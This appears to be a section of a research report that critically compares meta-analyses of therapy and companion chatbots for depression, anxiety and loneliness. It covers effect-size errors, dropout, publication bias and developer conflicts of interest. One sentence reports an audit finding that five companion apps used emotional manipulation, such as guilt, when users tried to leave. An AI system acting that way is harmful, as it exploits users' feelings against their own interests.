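### Why reviews of similar trials give different answers

A review's average depends partly on which trials the reviewers admit. The Zhang review covers only generative chatbots, which compose at least some of their own replies, and Huang and colleagues included only trials that used the PHQ-9. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that follow fixed rules with chatbots built on a language model. *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among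 Young People* (Feng, Hang and colleagues, 2025) included trials whose participants had an average age between 12 and 25. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included trials of adults who already had symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) also covers cognitive behavioural therapy chatbots, but only those that use AI.

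In this table, a positive number means that the chatbot group had fewer symptoms of depression than the comparison group, or improved more.

| Review | Chatbots or people covered | Studies of depression | Average effect (95% interval) | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | Any chatbot, any participants | 38 | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | About −0.5 to 1.15 (calculated above) |
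| Zhang and colleagues | Generative chatbots | 12 results | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | −0.51 to 1.54 |
| Du and colleagues | Rule-based chatbots | 8 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | |
| Du and colleagues | Language-model chatbots | 3 | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | |
| Feng and colleagues | Young people | 10 | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.82) | |
| Huang and colleagues | AI-driven chatbots, PHQ-9 only | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | −0.58 to 1.50 |
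| Gong and colleagues | Therapy chatbots, adults with symptoms | 27 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | −0.13 to 1.23 |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | AI-based therapy chatbots | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | |

The reviews' average effects range from 0.27 to 0.55, and most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the reviews disagree less than their headlines suggest. But they draw on many of the same trials, so they don't independently confirm one another. All four prediction intervals include zero.

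Huang and colleagues printed a p-value of 0.01 next to their average effect, which would make it clearly significant. But their interval includes zero, which requires a p-value above 0.05. The interval is the figure to use because it fits their conclusion that the effect was not significant.

Their result also depends heavily on one small trial. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 people from a university community to two weeks with Woebot or to an e-book about depression. The Woebot group averaged 11.14 on the PHQ-9 at the end, and the e-book group averaged 13.67. The published effect size was 0.44, but Huang and colleagues used 3.30 for the same trial, an effect that would move a person from the middle of the group to beyond the 99.9th percentile.

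The likely cause is a confusion between two measures of spread. The results table in the Woebot paper gives standard errors of 0.71 and 0.81, which describe the uncertainty of the two averages. They are much smaller than the standard deviations of individual scores, which were probably between four and five points. Mistaking one for the other gives almost exactly the figure in the review:

(13.67 − 11.14) / 0.76 ≈ 3.3

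When Huang and colleagues left this trial out, I² fell from 87% to 60%. The error may also have distorted their comparison of chatbot features. Woebot was one of the chatbots that scored highly for structured feedback, and as a group these appeared to reduce depression by 1.90 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the rest. Feng and colleagues also pooled the Woebot trial. If they had entered it at 3.30, their rule would have required them to flag it as an outlier, but they did not flag it.

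Dropping outliers can also mislead. The abstract by Feng and colleagues gives an effect of 0.61 instead of 0.50 because they excluded a trial of the problem-solving chatbot MYLO with a result far below the others. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a review of trials with university students, classes two MYLO comparisons as having an active conversational control, meaning the comparison group also had a form of conversation. This is a harder test, which may explain the excluded trial's poor result.

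Gong and colleagues removed five of their 27 depression trials as outliers. The prediction interval then ran from 0.21 to 1.10 and no longer included zero, and they took this as a sign of more consistent benefits in future settings. But removing the results that disagree most will almost always make the rest look consistent. Nearly a fifth of the trials were outliers, and a future trial could easily resemble one of them, so the wider interval from all 27 trials is the better forecast.

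Gong's larger average may also be partly a matter of units. Sohn and colleagues compared final scores and divided by the spread of those scores. Gong and colleagues compared each group's change since the start, and appear to have divided by the spread of the changes. Changes usually vary less than scores, because people who start with high scores tend to finish with fairly high ones:

spread of changes = spread of scores × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

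Here *r* is the correlation between scores before and after, and the formula assumes scores are equally spread at both times. When a trial reported too little detail, Gong and colleagues assumed an *r* of 0.85 for depression, which makes the spread of changes 0.55 times the spread of scores. An effect of 0.55 on their scale would then be 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30 on Sohn's. The conversion is rough because *r* differs between trials, but it shows that 0.55 and 0.31 could reflect much the same benefit.

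Du and colleagues had too few trials to show which kind of chatbot works better for depression. Language-model chatbots had the higher average effect, but it came from three studies. With so few, a confidence interval extends at least four standard errors on either side of the average instead of about two. The estimated difference between the two kinds of chatbot was 0.10 in favour of language models, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.75. Sohn and colleagues included eight generative chatbots and also found no significant difference. Their search ended in October 2025, so even the newest of these trials tested models that are now more than a year old.

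The evidence for anxiety is weaker in most of the reviews. Gong and colleagues found an effect of 0.26, but the review of AI-based therapy chatbots found only 0.03 across eight studies, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.15. Feng and colleagues found no significant effect in young people. They suggest that chatbots seldom include exposure, which means gradually facing what one fears. It would be worth testing whether exposure helps by randomly assigning people to the same chatbot with or without exposure exercises.

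### What the comparison groups did

The pooled effects of chatbots are not consistently larger when the comparison group gets nothing, although they should be. In the trials that Gong and colleagues reviewed, the effect on depression was 0.49 compared with passive groups, such as people on a waiting list, and 0.60 compared with active ones. The effect on anxiety was 0.28 compared with passive groups and 0.18 compared with active ones. Neither difference between passive and active comparisons was significant. Du and colleagues found that rule-based chatbots reduced depression by 0.29 more than no treatment and by 0.24 more than self-help reading, but the interval for reading ran from −0.98 to 1.45.

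One reason may be that "active" comparisons differ widely. Gong and colleagues used the label for other treatments, usual care and placebo activities. The e-book in the Woebot trial was nominally an active comparison, but only 13 people in that group left comments suggesting they had read it at least once. If people didn't read the book, comparing Woebot with it was close to comparing Woebot with no treatment.

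The review of university students separated trials that compared chatbots with conversation from those that used other comparisons. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations relative to inactive or low-intensity alternatives. In the two MYLO comparisons, which tested against conversation, the estimate favoured the control by 0.17, with an interval from −0.58 to 0.91 (positive values favour the control). Two comparisons are too few to show that chatbots add nothing to conversation, but most of the favourable evidence comes from easier tests.

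Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list helps a health service decide whether to offer the chatbot now or leave people waiting, but it cannot show which part of the offer helped. In the four-week trial of Therabot, for example, people used the chatbot under clinical supervision. If such a group improves more than people on a waiting list, the difference includes the effects of the chatbot's techniques, the staff's attention and the hope that comes with finally getting help. To isolate the effect of the techniques, researchers would have to give the comparison group an equally attentive chatbot that does not teach those techniques.

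### Who stops using the chatbot

Researchers have tested mental health apps even more often than chatbots. Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* describes a meta-analysis of 176 randomised trials, based on a search in June 2023. More than 100 of those trials were new since the previous meta-analysis in 2019. Dropout is a recurring problem in these trials. According to APsA's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, about a quarter of participants in a 2024 meta-analysis of apps dropped out early.

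Chatbots do not seem to have solved the problem of dropout. Gong and colleagues found an average dropout rate of 22%, and programme completion rates ranged from 2.8% to 94%. Du and colleagues found a lower average dropout rate of 15%, although one study lost 72% of its participants. Many of the trials sent regular email reminders, which people who download an app on their own may not get.

In Gong's review, 16 of the 29 trials analysed only the people who finished, which can overstate the benefit of offering a chatbot. Suppose 100 people start using one and 22 give up. If the chatbot improves the other 78 people's scores by 0.5 standard deviations and does nothing for those who left, the average benefit of offering it is 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.39 standard deviations, but a trial that counts only finishers would report 0.5.

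Uneven dropout is a problem here too. In the Woebot trial, 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group, which could have made Woebot look better or worse than it was. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no significant differences at the start between people who left and people who stayed, but that comparison doesn't show how either group felt two weeks later.

Huang and colleagues looked for design features that keep people using a chatbot. For chatbots they rated as emotionally responsive, the odds of completing the programme were about three times as high as in the comparison group. The odds were about the same in both groups when the chatbot was less responsive. Emotional responsiveness was less clearly linked to relief from depression. These patterns are only suggestive, because they rated the chatbots from published descriptions without observing them.

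Researchers can count finishing a therapy course as a success, but AI companions usually have no end point, and heavy use of them may be a sign of dependence. A warm manner that helps someone complete eight lessons on depression might therefore be a risk in a product that people can use every night for years.

### From symptoms to loneliness

These reviews contain very little evidence about loneliness. Only one of the 44 results that Zhang and colleagues pooled in their review of generative chatbots was for loneliness. Two of the 11 trials in Huang's review used a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and one of those analyzed just 18 people, three of them in the comparison group. Wang and colleagues' trial of a therapy chatbot with Chinese students is an exception, since it measured both depression and loneliness.

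Depression and loneliness are related, so relief from one might bring some relief from the other. If each standard deviation of improvement in depression reduced loneliness by half a standard deviation, a chatbot with the average effect on depression would reduce loneliness by about 0.16 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 1,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the median trial in Sohn's review had 124. The real effect may be smaller still, because someone can learn to challenge gloomy thoughts, sleep better and score lower on the PHQ-9 while still having nobody to spend time with.

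Chatbots that relieved depression did not reliably improve even closely related feelings. Feng and colleagues found almost no effect on positive feelings (0.01), stress (0.002) or general well-being (0.04) in young people. Only four trials measured stress and four measured well-being, so the intervals include small benefits or harms. Still, the results give little reason to expect therapy chatbots to improve these outcomes, which are closer than depression to what companion studies usually measure.

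One finding in the Zhang review seems to favour companions. Chatbots whose main purpose was social interaction or emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for chatbots that helped with specific tasks. But the task-oriented chatbots were not mostly therapy programmes, which makes the result less encouraging. They included ChatGPT answering patients' questions about anaesthesia and knee surgery, and chatbots with which students practised spoken English. These are poor benchmarks for emotional support because they were not used for it. Only seven of the 19 chatbot groups used a socially oriented chatbot, and those trials also differed in their participants, comparison groups and length.

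The average for nonclinical samples may be more relevant to AI companions than the overall average. Sohn and colleagues found an effect of only 0.07 on depression in people recruited without regard to symptoms, a group that would include many people who chat with an AI for company. The clinical trials suggest that lonely people who are also depressed may gain more, but those trials mostly tested programmes with a therapeutic goal. One of the larger exceptions gave young adults with mild symptoms a companion bot from Douyin, a Chinese video app, for 28 days. More trials of this kind, with loneliness as a main outcome, would be a better guide to companions than another trial of a therapy course.

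The trials also provide little evidence about long-term effects, because most of the results come from the end of the programme. In nine trials with a later follow-up, Gong and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.32 (prediction interval −0.29 to 0.93), compared with 0.55 at the end of treatment. The longest follow-up was six months. Talking to a companion for three years is a different kind of exposure from taking a four-week course.

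### How chatbots compare with other help for loneliness

AI companions can be compared with other ways of reducing loneliness. Lasgaard, Løvschall and colleagues (2022), in *Are loneliness interventions effective in reducing loneliness?*, pooled 128 studies, 54 of them randomised trials, of programmes that included social support, social skills training, psychological treatment and widening social networks. *Tackling social disconnection*, a review of reviews, reports that in the randomised trials the programmes had reduced loneliness by an average of 0.47 standard deviations (interval 0.33 to 0.61) up to four weeks after they ended. The average was 0.49 in the 18 studies that measured loneliness between five and 26 weeks afterwards.

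Results vary widely here too. I² was 83%, and the method used above for Sohn's results gives a prediction interval from about −0.5 to 1.4, so a new befriending scheme might not beat a chatbot. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, a more recent meta-analysis of 16 randomised trials, found a larger effect of 0.65, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 1.26 and the effect was no longer significant at follow-up.

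In the 2022 review, group programmes reduced loneliness by 0.53 and individual ones by 0.31. This fits the idea that lonely people benefit from contact with others, which the trial by Li and colleagues also suggests. But the support is weak because the two types of programme may have served different people. Age, for example, could matter, since participants aged 65 and over improved by 0.60 and those aged 25 and under by 0.30.

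The closest pooled figure for chatbots comes from *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review of studies with older people. Across ten studies, loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.27 in the six that did not use a robot. These figures appear to compare the same people before and after the programme, so they include regression to the mean and anything else that changed during the study. They therefore don't show that chatbots achieve most of the 0.47 found in randomised trials of other programmes.

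Digital programmes in the 2022 review reduced loneliness by 0.38, the same figure as the advantage of a caring companion over a formal assistant in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. The two results are hardly comparable. De Freitas and colleagues compared the companion with a deliberately cold chatbot straight after a fifteen-minute chat, whereas the review's figure covers whole courses and many different comparison groups. Even for digital help in general, the evidence is thin. *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, Buchtova and colleagues, 2026) found only seven randomised trials that met its criteria, with 580 participants in total.

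## Publication bias and research by the makers of the products

A review can average only the results that researchers have made available. Publication bias arises when a study's chance of publication depends on its result, for example because teams write up the trials that worked and abandon the rest. The average of the published trials would then be too high, even if every one of them were honest and well run.

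### How missing trials inflate an average

The distortion is greatest among small trials, because they need a large effect to reach statistical significance. In a trial of *n* people in two equal groups, the standard error of a standardised effect is about 2 / √*n*. An effect has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual threshold:

smallest significant effect ≈ 1.96 × 2 / √*n* ≈ 3.9 / √*n*

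Suppose that a chatbot reduces loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, that many teams test it, and that only teams with a significant benefit publish.

| People in each trial | Smallest significant effect | Teams that reach it | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 11% | 0.69 |
| 124 (the median in Sohn's review) | 0.35 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 89% | 0.21 |

If the true effect is 0.2 and only significant results are published, a trial with 50 participants that measures the effect accurately will go unpublished, because 0.2 is not significant in a sample that small. The few trials that are published overestimated the effect by chance, and on average they report more than three times its true size. Pooling more of these trials would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

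Real selection is less strict. If teams with 50 participants published every significant benefit and one in five of their other results, the published average would be about 0.35. Selection can also happen within a trial, when a team measures loneliness, mood, stress and sleep but emphasises whichever improved. Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan of the outcomes and analysis in advance, lets readers check whether the team changed its main outcome.

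### Looking for the gap

Reviewers can look for signs of unpublished trials with a funnel plot, which shows each trial as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large trials cluster near the top and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, one bottom corner is empty and the funnel is lopsided.

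Egger's test checks for this by fitting a line through the results, with more weight on the precise ones:

trial result = *a* + *b* × standard error

If *b* is zero, small and large trials show the same effect on average. If it is significantly different from zero, the funnel plot is lopsided.

Trim-and-fill is also meant to correct the average. It removes the most extreme small trials from the crowded side until the remaining dots are symmetrical, and finds their centre. It then puts the removed trials back, adds a mirror image of each on the empty side to stand in for the missing trials, and recalculates the average.

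Both methods assume that small and large trials would find the same average effect if researchers published every trial. That is doubtful for chatbots. In the review by Sohn and colleagues, the average effect on depression was much larger in clinical samples than in nonclinical ones. The clinical trials were also much smaller, with a median of 64 people compared with about 200, so the funnel plot would probably have been lopsided even if no trial were missing.

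High heterogeneity can also hide a real gap in the funnel plot. In a trial of 124 people, chance gives results a standard deviation of about 0.18, but the true effects in Sohn's depression trials seemed to have a standard deviation of about 0.41. The dots therefore scatter mainly because the chatbots, participants and comparison groups differ, which makes it hard to tell whether trials are missing from one corner of the plot. Trim-and-fill may then add trials that never took place or fail to add missing trials that did.

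### Why chatbot reviews reach different verdicts

Using Egger's test, Sohn and colleagues found significant asymmetry for depression (p = 0.002) but not for anxiety (p = 0.098). Egger's test can give false alarms with standardised effects because the formula for their standard error includes the effect itself, so larger effects automatically have somewhat larger standard errors. Sohn and colleagues therefore also ran a modified test, which was still significant for depression. Its published p-value of 0.007 does not match its test statistic, which implies about 0.03, but the result is significant either way.

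Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed trials with adolescents and young adults, mostly aged 15 to 39, in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health*. (They are a different team from the Feng and colleagues whose review appears in the previous section.) They also found asymmetry for depression (p = 0.02) but not for anxiety (p = 0.18). Trim-and-fill added no trials, and they concluded that publication bias had a negligible impact.

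That conclusion is too reassuring, because trim-and-fill is unreliable when results vary as much as these did (I² was 81% for depression). The paper also describes the adjusted averages as identical to the original ones, although the figure for overall mental distress changed from 0.35 to 0.37. Trim-and-fill had added no studies, so the change probably came from using two statistics programs.

Gong and colleagues found no significant asymmetry in their 27 depression trials (p = 0.335). A likely reason is that all their participants had symptoms, whereas the other two reviews mixed people with and without symptoms. If the asymmetry in those reviews came largely from combining small clinical trials with large nonclinical ones, it should be weaker in a review without the nonclinical trials. This explanation fits all three results, but a test on 27 varied trials could also miss a real asymmetry.

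A team that publishes a trial because depression improved will usually report anxiety in the same article, even if anxiety didn't improve. Selective publication would then affect anxiety results less, which may explain the difference between depression and anxiety. But the effects on anxiety also varied more in Sohn's review, so the test was less likely to detect a gap.

The reviewers' rules may have excluded some null results. Both Sohn's and Feng's teams left out conference abstracts and work that had not been peer reviewed. This keeps out unchecked findings, but a trial with disappointing results may never get past the preprint stage. Feng and colleagues also had to omit five of their 31 trials from the pooled analysis because the articles reported too few numbers.

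### A very large effect from 174 people

*General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of how chatbots affect social connectedness (loneliness, social support, communication and empathy). Four experimental studies with a total of 174 people gave an average effect of 1.29 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.51), enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 90th percentile. Four surveys with 3,325 people found no significant association between chatbot use and connectedness.

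The review is a preprint that has not passed peer review. The Journal of Medical Internet Research lists it as no longer under consideration as of 29 May 2026, which could mean the journal rejected it or the authors withdrew it.

Selective publication alone is unlikely to explain an effect of 1.29. The experimental studies had about 44 people each, so an effect would need to reach about 0.6 to be significant in a comparison of two equal groups. If the true effect were 0.2 and only significant benefits were published, the published average would be about 0.7. Reporting only some outcomes and analyses could push that average higher, but differences in study design probably contributed too.

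With 174 people split into two groups, an effect of 1.29 should have an interval of about 0.96 to 1.62, or wider if the studies' true effects differ. The published interval is narrower, even though the results varied considerably. The studies may have compared people with their earlier selves, which can produce an interval this narrow but includes regression to the mean and anything else that changed in the meantime in the effect. The analysis may also have treated overlapping results as separate evidence, since the four studies supplied 11 effects.

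The experimental and survey results also answer different questions. Wei and colleagues describe the experiments as structured, purpose-built interactions under controlled conditions, whereas the surveys covered everyday use. A chatbot that coaches people in empathy might greatly raise their empathy scores without making them less lonely. In the surveys, people who were already lonely may have been more likely to use a chatbot.

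The surveys are only weak evidence that chatbots make no difference. Their average association was −0.10, but the interval ran from −0.75 to 0.55, which includes strong associations in both directions. The large number of participants did little to narrow the interval because the four surveys' results differed so much (I² was 99.8%).

Eight studies are too few to separate small-study bias from differences in design. Larger experiments are a better guide, and they found far smaller benefits. In De Freitas's experiment, for example, a caring companion had a 0.38 advantage over a cold assistant. Wei and colleagues are also cautious, and report that their experimental average depended heavily on individual studies.

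### When good and bad news both sell

Publication bias in medicine usually favours studies that find a treatment works, but in research on AI companions it can also favour alarming results. Companies can advertise findings of benefit, and journalists, campaigners and lawyers take an interest in findings of harm. A finding that a chatbot makes no difference is less newsworthy.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness and 200 teams each test it on 100 people. By chance, about five teams will find a significant benefit and about five a significant harm, averaging 0.47 standard deviations in each case. If only these ten teams publish, half the published studies will show a benefit and half a harm. The pooled average will still be about zero, and Egger's test will probably not detect the bias, because the missing trials are in the middle of the funnel plot rather than on one side.

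This kind of selection could make studies of AI companions appear to disagree more than they do, but it is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. The French trial was too large for chance to produce a big effect, and some null results do get published. De Freitas's 2026 review lists the trial comparing Replika with word games as a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection. The number of similar trials that remain unpublished is unknown.

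Publicity can exaggerate results in both directions even when the articles are careful. UNIST overstated the fall in loneliness among Luda Lee's users, and HIIT described an observational study of distress among Replika users as if it showed causation. People who read only the announcements would think the two studies conflicted more than they did.

### Do developers get better results?

People who make or sell a product have a reason to hope it works. *Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions*, a 2026 preprint, examined 229 randomised trials from 29 systematic reviews of digital tools for nutrition, maternal health, mental health and sleep. Developers were directly involved in 73% of the trials. The odds of a statistically significant result were 1.23 times as high in these trials as in independent ones (95% interval 1.16 to 1.31).

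An odds ratio of 1.23 is a small difference. If 60% of independent trials found a significant result, their odds would be 60 / 40 = 1.5. The figure for developer-involved trials would then be about 65%:

1.5 × 1.23 ≈ 1.85, and 1.85 / 2.85 ≈ 0.65

The interval is also much too narrow. The analysis weighted trials by sample size, so one trial of 1,000 people counted as much as 20 trials of 50. But each trial either involves the developer or doesn't, so recruiting more participants adds no evidence about the effect of that involvement. If we count each trial once and keep the 60% assumption, the interval around 1.23 runs from about 0.7 to 2.2. The data are therefore compatible with no developer effect or with one much larger than 1.23.

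Even a real difference would not prove that developers distort their results. They might test better products, recruit more people, keep participants more engaged or choose easier comparison groups. The ratio is based on the number of significant results, not the size of the benefit, so it can't show how much the average effect would shrink if only independent teams ran trials.

Developer-involved trials were also more likely to be preregistered, with odds 2.47 times as high. Preregistration makes it easier to catch changes to the planned outcomes, but a preregistered trial can still compare an app with a waiting list. Because the 229 trials came from published reviews, the ratio excludes any trial that a company ran but never released.

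Independent research also has weaknesses. *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps* (Linardon, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found minimal evidence that such trials had improved over time. It is therefore better to check how a team ran its trial than to rely on who paid for it.

### Woebot's article and its press release

The first trial of Woebot, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, had an author from Woebot Labs, the company that made the chatbot. Stanford University collected the questionnaire data, which gave some protection against interference. After two weeks, the Woebot group was less depressed than the group given an e-book, and the difference remained significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

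The two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety. The Woebot group averaged 17.35 points at the end and the e-book group 16.84. Among people who finished the trial, anxiety had fallen in both groups. In a press release on the day the article appeared, Woebot Labs (2017) announced that students who used Woebot had reported a significant reduction in depression and anxiety. The announcement was true, but it left out the similar fall in anxiety among students given the e-book.

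The researchers considered the trial exempt from public registration because it involved a nonclinical population, although nearly half the students had depression scores in the moderately severe or severe range. Without a registered plan, readers cannot check whether depression was always the main outcome. If the trial had failed and stayed unpublished, a search of trial registries would not have found it.

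Research can be publicly funded without being independent of the company that makes the product. Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder and a co-author of the trial, disclosed in her slides for a *National Academies AI and Neuroscience Workshop* that she was an employee with stock options and that the company had since received federal research grants. One grant was for a trial of Woebot for substance use disorders.

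Four of the 39 trials in Sohn's review used versions of Woebot. People can no longer use the app; HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that Woebot Health planned to retire it on 30 June 2025.

### The Flourish trial

A newer company trial is easier to check because the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and published their data and code. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, a wellness app with a chatbot called Sunnie that suggests activities such as breathing exercises or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to six weeks with the app or to a waiting list. Two authors work for the company and sit on its board, and De Freitas advises it and owns shares. The three authors without ties to the company led recruitment and data collection.

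Loneliness fell in both groups, but it fell by about 0.05 points more every two weeks in the app group. Over six weeks, the difference adds up to 0.15 points, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation if the researchers scored the three questions in the usual way, from 3 to 9. The clearest benefit was in positive feelings, which were 0.33 standard deviations higher in the app group at the end. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

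The two groups diverged significantly over time on six main outcomes, including loneliness, belonging and resilience, but all six p-values lay between 0.02 and 0.05. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, about three quarters of its significant results should have p-values below 0.01. The outcomes are related and came from the same students, so one slightly lucky sample could have produced the whole pattern. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would probably find smaller effects, though it is not evidence of misconduct.

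Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison group cannot rule out the effects of attention or of knowing what the researchers hoped to find. They interpret students' use of the app more generously, citing an average of 3.49 days a week as a sign of its "intrinsic appeal". But their averages for the three two-week periods add up to 15.9 days over six weeks, or about 2.6 a week. Only 43% of students followed the researchers' request to use it at least twice a week throughout.

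Readers can also miss a conflict of interest when researchers cite a result in another paper. The trial article discloses De Freitas's shares at the start. His 2026 review, a working paper, cites the trial as evidence that companions can help. It mentions funding from Harvard Business School but not the shares.

He has published criticism of the industry despite his financial interest in it. The same review describes his team's audit of companion apps, which found that five of them used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when users tried to leave. However, these findings need not hurt Flourish, which presents itself as encouraging users to connect with other people.

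### Research inside AI companies

The strongest argument for company research is that only the companies have the data. By OpenAI's estimate, about three in every 2,000 ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week, too few to study in an ordinary survey. With chat logs, researchers also don't have to rely on users' memories.

OpenAI has also published some uncomfortable results, including a link between heavy use of ChatGPT and emotional dependence. Such findings are more believable because a company gains less from them than from reassuring ones. But the company can still benefit from how it presents them. For example, OpenAI released its figures on users in crisis in an announcement about improvements to ChatGPT's responses.

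The main argument against company research is that the company influences which questions get asked. For example, the trial by MIT and OpenAI had no group without ChatGPT, so it could not have found that ChatGPT makes people lonelier. Tests for publication bias cannot detect studies that nobody ran. Outsiders also cannot repeat an analysis of private conversations to check for mistakes.

Anthropic's pilot gave outside researchers more control over the questions, but they still depended on the company's own product, Claude, to read the conversations correctly.

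Social media companies have faced the same criticism. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's unpublished research on Instagram and teenagers' body image. Facebook's parent company, Meta, worked with university researchers on experiments around the 2020 American election. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the studies rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the researchers relied on Meta for access to the data. Outside researchers who study conversations with Claude or ChatGPT depend on Anthropic and OpenAI in much the same way.

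## How to test whether two studies really disagree

To check whether two conflicting studies asked the same question, write each study's estimand in a single row, ideally before looking at the results.

| Study | People | Product | Compared with | Amount of use | Outcome | When | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Paid online volunteers | Caring companion | Limited bot | 15 minutes, once | Loneliness now | Straight after | None |
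| Li and colleagues | First-term students | Supportive bot | One-sentence journal | Daily texting | Loneliness | Two weeks | Guingrich and Graziano |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 volunteers | Replika | Word games | Ten minutes a day | Loneliness, social health | Three weeks | Li and colleagues |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 volunteers | ChatGPT | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Participants' choice | Loneliness | Four weeks | None |
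| Fréget and colleagues | French adults | AI tool of their choice | Life as usual | One personal conversation a day or more | Loneliness | Four weeks | Zhao and colleagues, loosely |
| Zhao and colleagues | Daily ChatGPT users | AI assistants | One day without AI | None for two weeks | Loneliness | During the two weeks | Fréget and colleagues, loosely |
| Folk and Dunn | Adults in four countries | Any chatbot used socially | Less social use | Participants' choice | Emotional isolation | Four months later | None |

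A study with several comparison groups needs several rows. The table leaves out the students in Li's trial who texted another student, for example.

Only one pair of studies comes close to testing the same thing. Li's team and Guingrich and Graziano both tested whether a short daily chat works better than a short solitary task with words after two or three weeks, and neither found that it did. The French trial and Zhao's experiment are a looser match. Both compare more AI use with less, but the French participants added personal conversations, whereas Zhao's gave up a tool they used mainly for productivity. Both results point towards less loneliness with less AI use. Most of the conflicts that reach the headlines are between studies that use the word "loneliness" but have little else in common.

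Deciding what counts as a match takes judgement. Someone who thinks writing a sentence about the day eases loneliness would not count a journal and Wordle as a match. A difference between two cells matters only if it could plausibly change the effect, and it is fairer to argue about that before anyone knows the results.

### Testing the difference between two results

To check whether two results differ by more than chance, test the difference itself, using the standard error of each estimate:

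standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues with 713 people, loneliness was 0.40 standard deviations lower with a companion than with a limited bot. The standard error is about 2 / √713 = 0.075. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI lowered loneliness by 0.099, with a p-value of 0.028. That p-value puts the estimate about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.099 / 2.2 = 0.045. If we express both as the effect of having AI, they are −0.40 and +0.10:

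difference = 0.10 − (−0.40) = 0.50

standard error = √(0.075² + 0.045²) ≈ 0.087

0.50 / 0.087 ≈ 5.7

Anything beyond 1.96 is significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap. But the two studies differ in every column of the table, so the test shows only that at least one of those differences, or a flaw in one of the studies, matters. It doesn't show that the studies contradict each other. The size of the gap is also rough, because one team divided its effect by the spread of momentary feelings and the other by the spread of a more lasting measure.

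De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with a limited bot in two more closely matched experiments. The companion's advantages of 0.50 and 0.40 differ by only about one standard error, so these results give little evidence of disagreement.

Two results differ significantly if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This is a useful shortcut, but results can also differ significantly when the intervals overlap. When both estimates have the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 standard errors between them is significant, but the intervals don't separate until the gap exceeds 3.9.

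A finding that two trials agree also needs checking, because small trials can miss a real difference. With about 200 people in Li's comparison and 155 who finished Guingrich and Graziano's, the two results would have to differ by about 0.42 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. If one chatbot reduced loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations and the other had no effect, we would probably still conclude that the trials agree.

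### Why comparing trials can mislead

If two results differ by more than chance, it is tempting to look for a moderator by comparing the trials. Imagine two trials of the same companion with 100 people each:

| Trial | Lonely participants | Other participants | Effect on everyone's loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with sitting in silence | 80 | 20 | −0.4 |
| Compared with word games | 20 | 80 | 0 |

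Reviewers who pool all the lonely participants will find an average effect of (80 × −0.4 + 20 × 0) / 100 = −0.32, compared with −0.08 for everyone else. The companion seems to help lonely people four times as much, but loneliness made no difference to the effect in either trial, and the comparison group created the whole pattern.

Statisticians call this aggregation bias. In *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis*, Siegel, Koopmeiners and colleagues (2025) explain it as confounding between trials, and suggest that researchers overlook it because every trial was randomised. Randomisation only determines who gets the chatbot within a trial, not which trial a person joins.

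The distortion can reverse a result. Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments*, reanalysed trials that sent stroke patients home early with support, which shortened their hospital stay. The benefit was smaller in trials where more patients had a carer. But within the trials, early discharge shortened the stay by an average of 6.6 days more for patients with a carer than for those without, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Fisher and colleagues pooled all the patients with carers and compared them with all those without, as many reviewers do, they found no significant difference in benefit.

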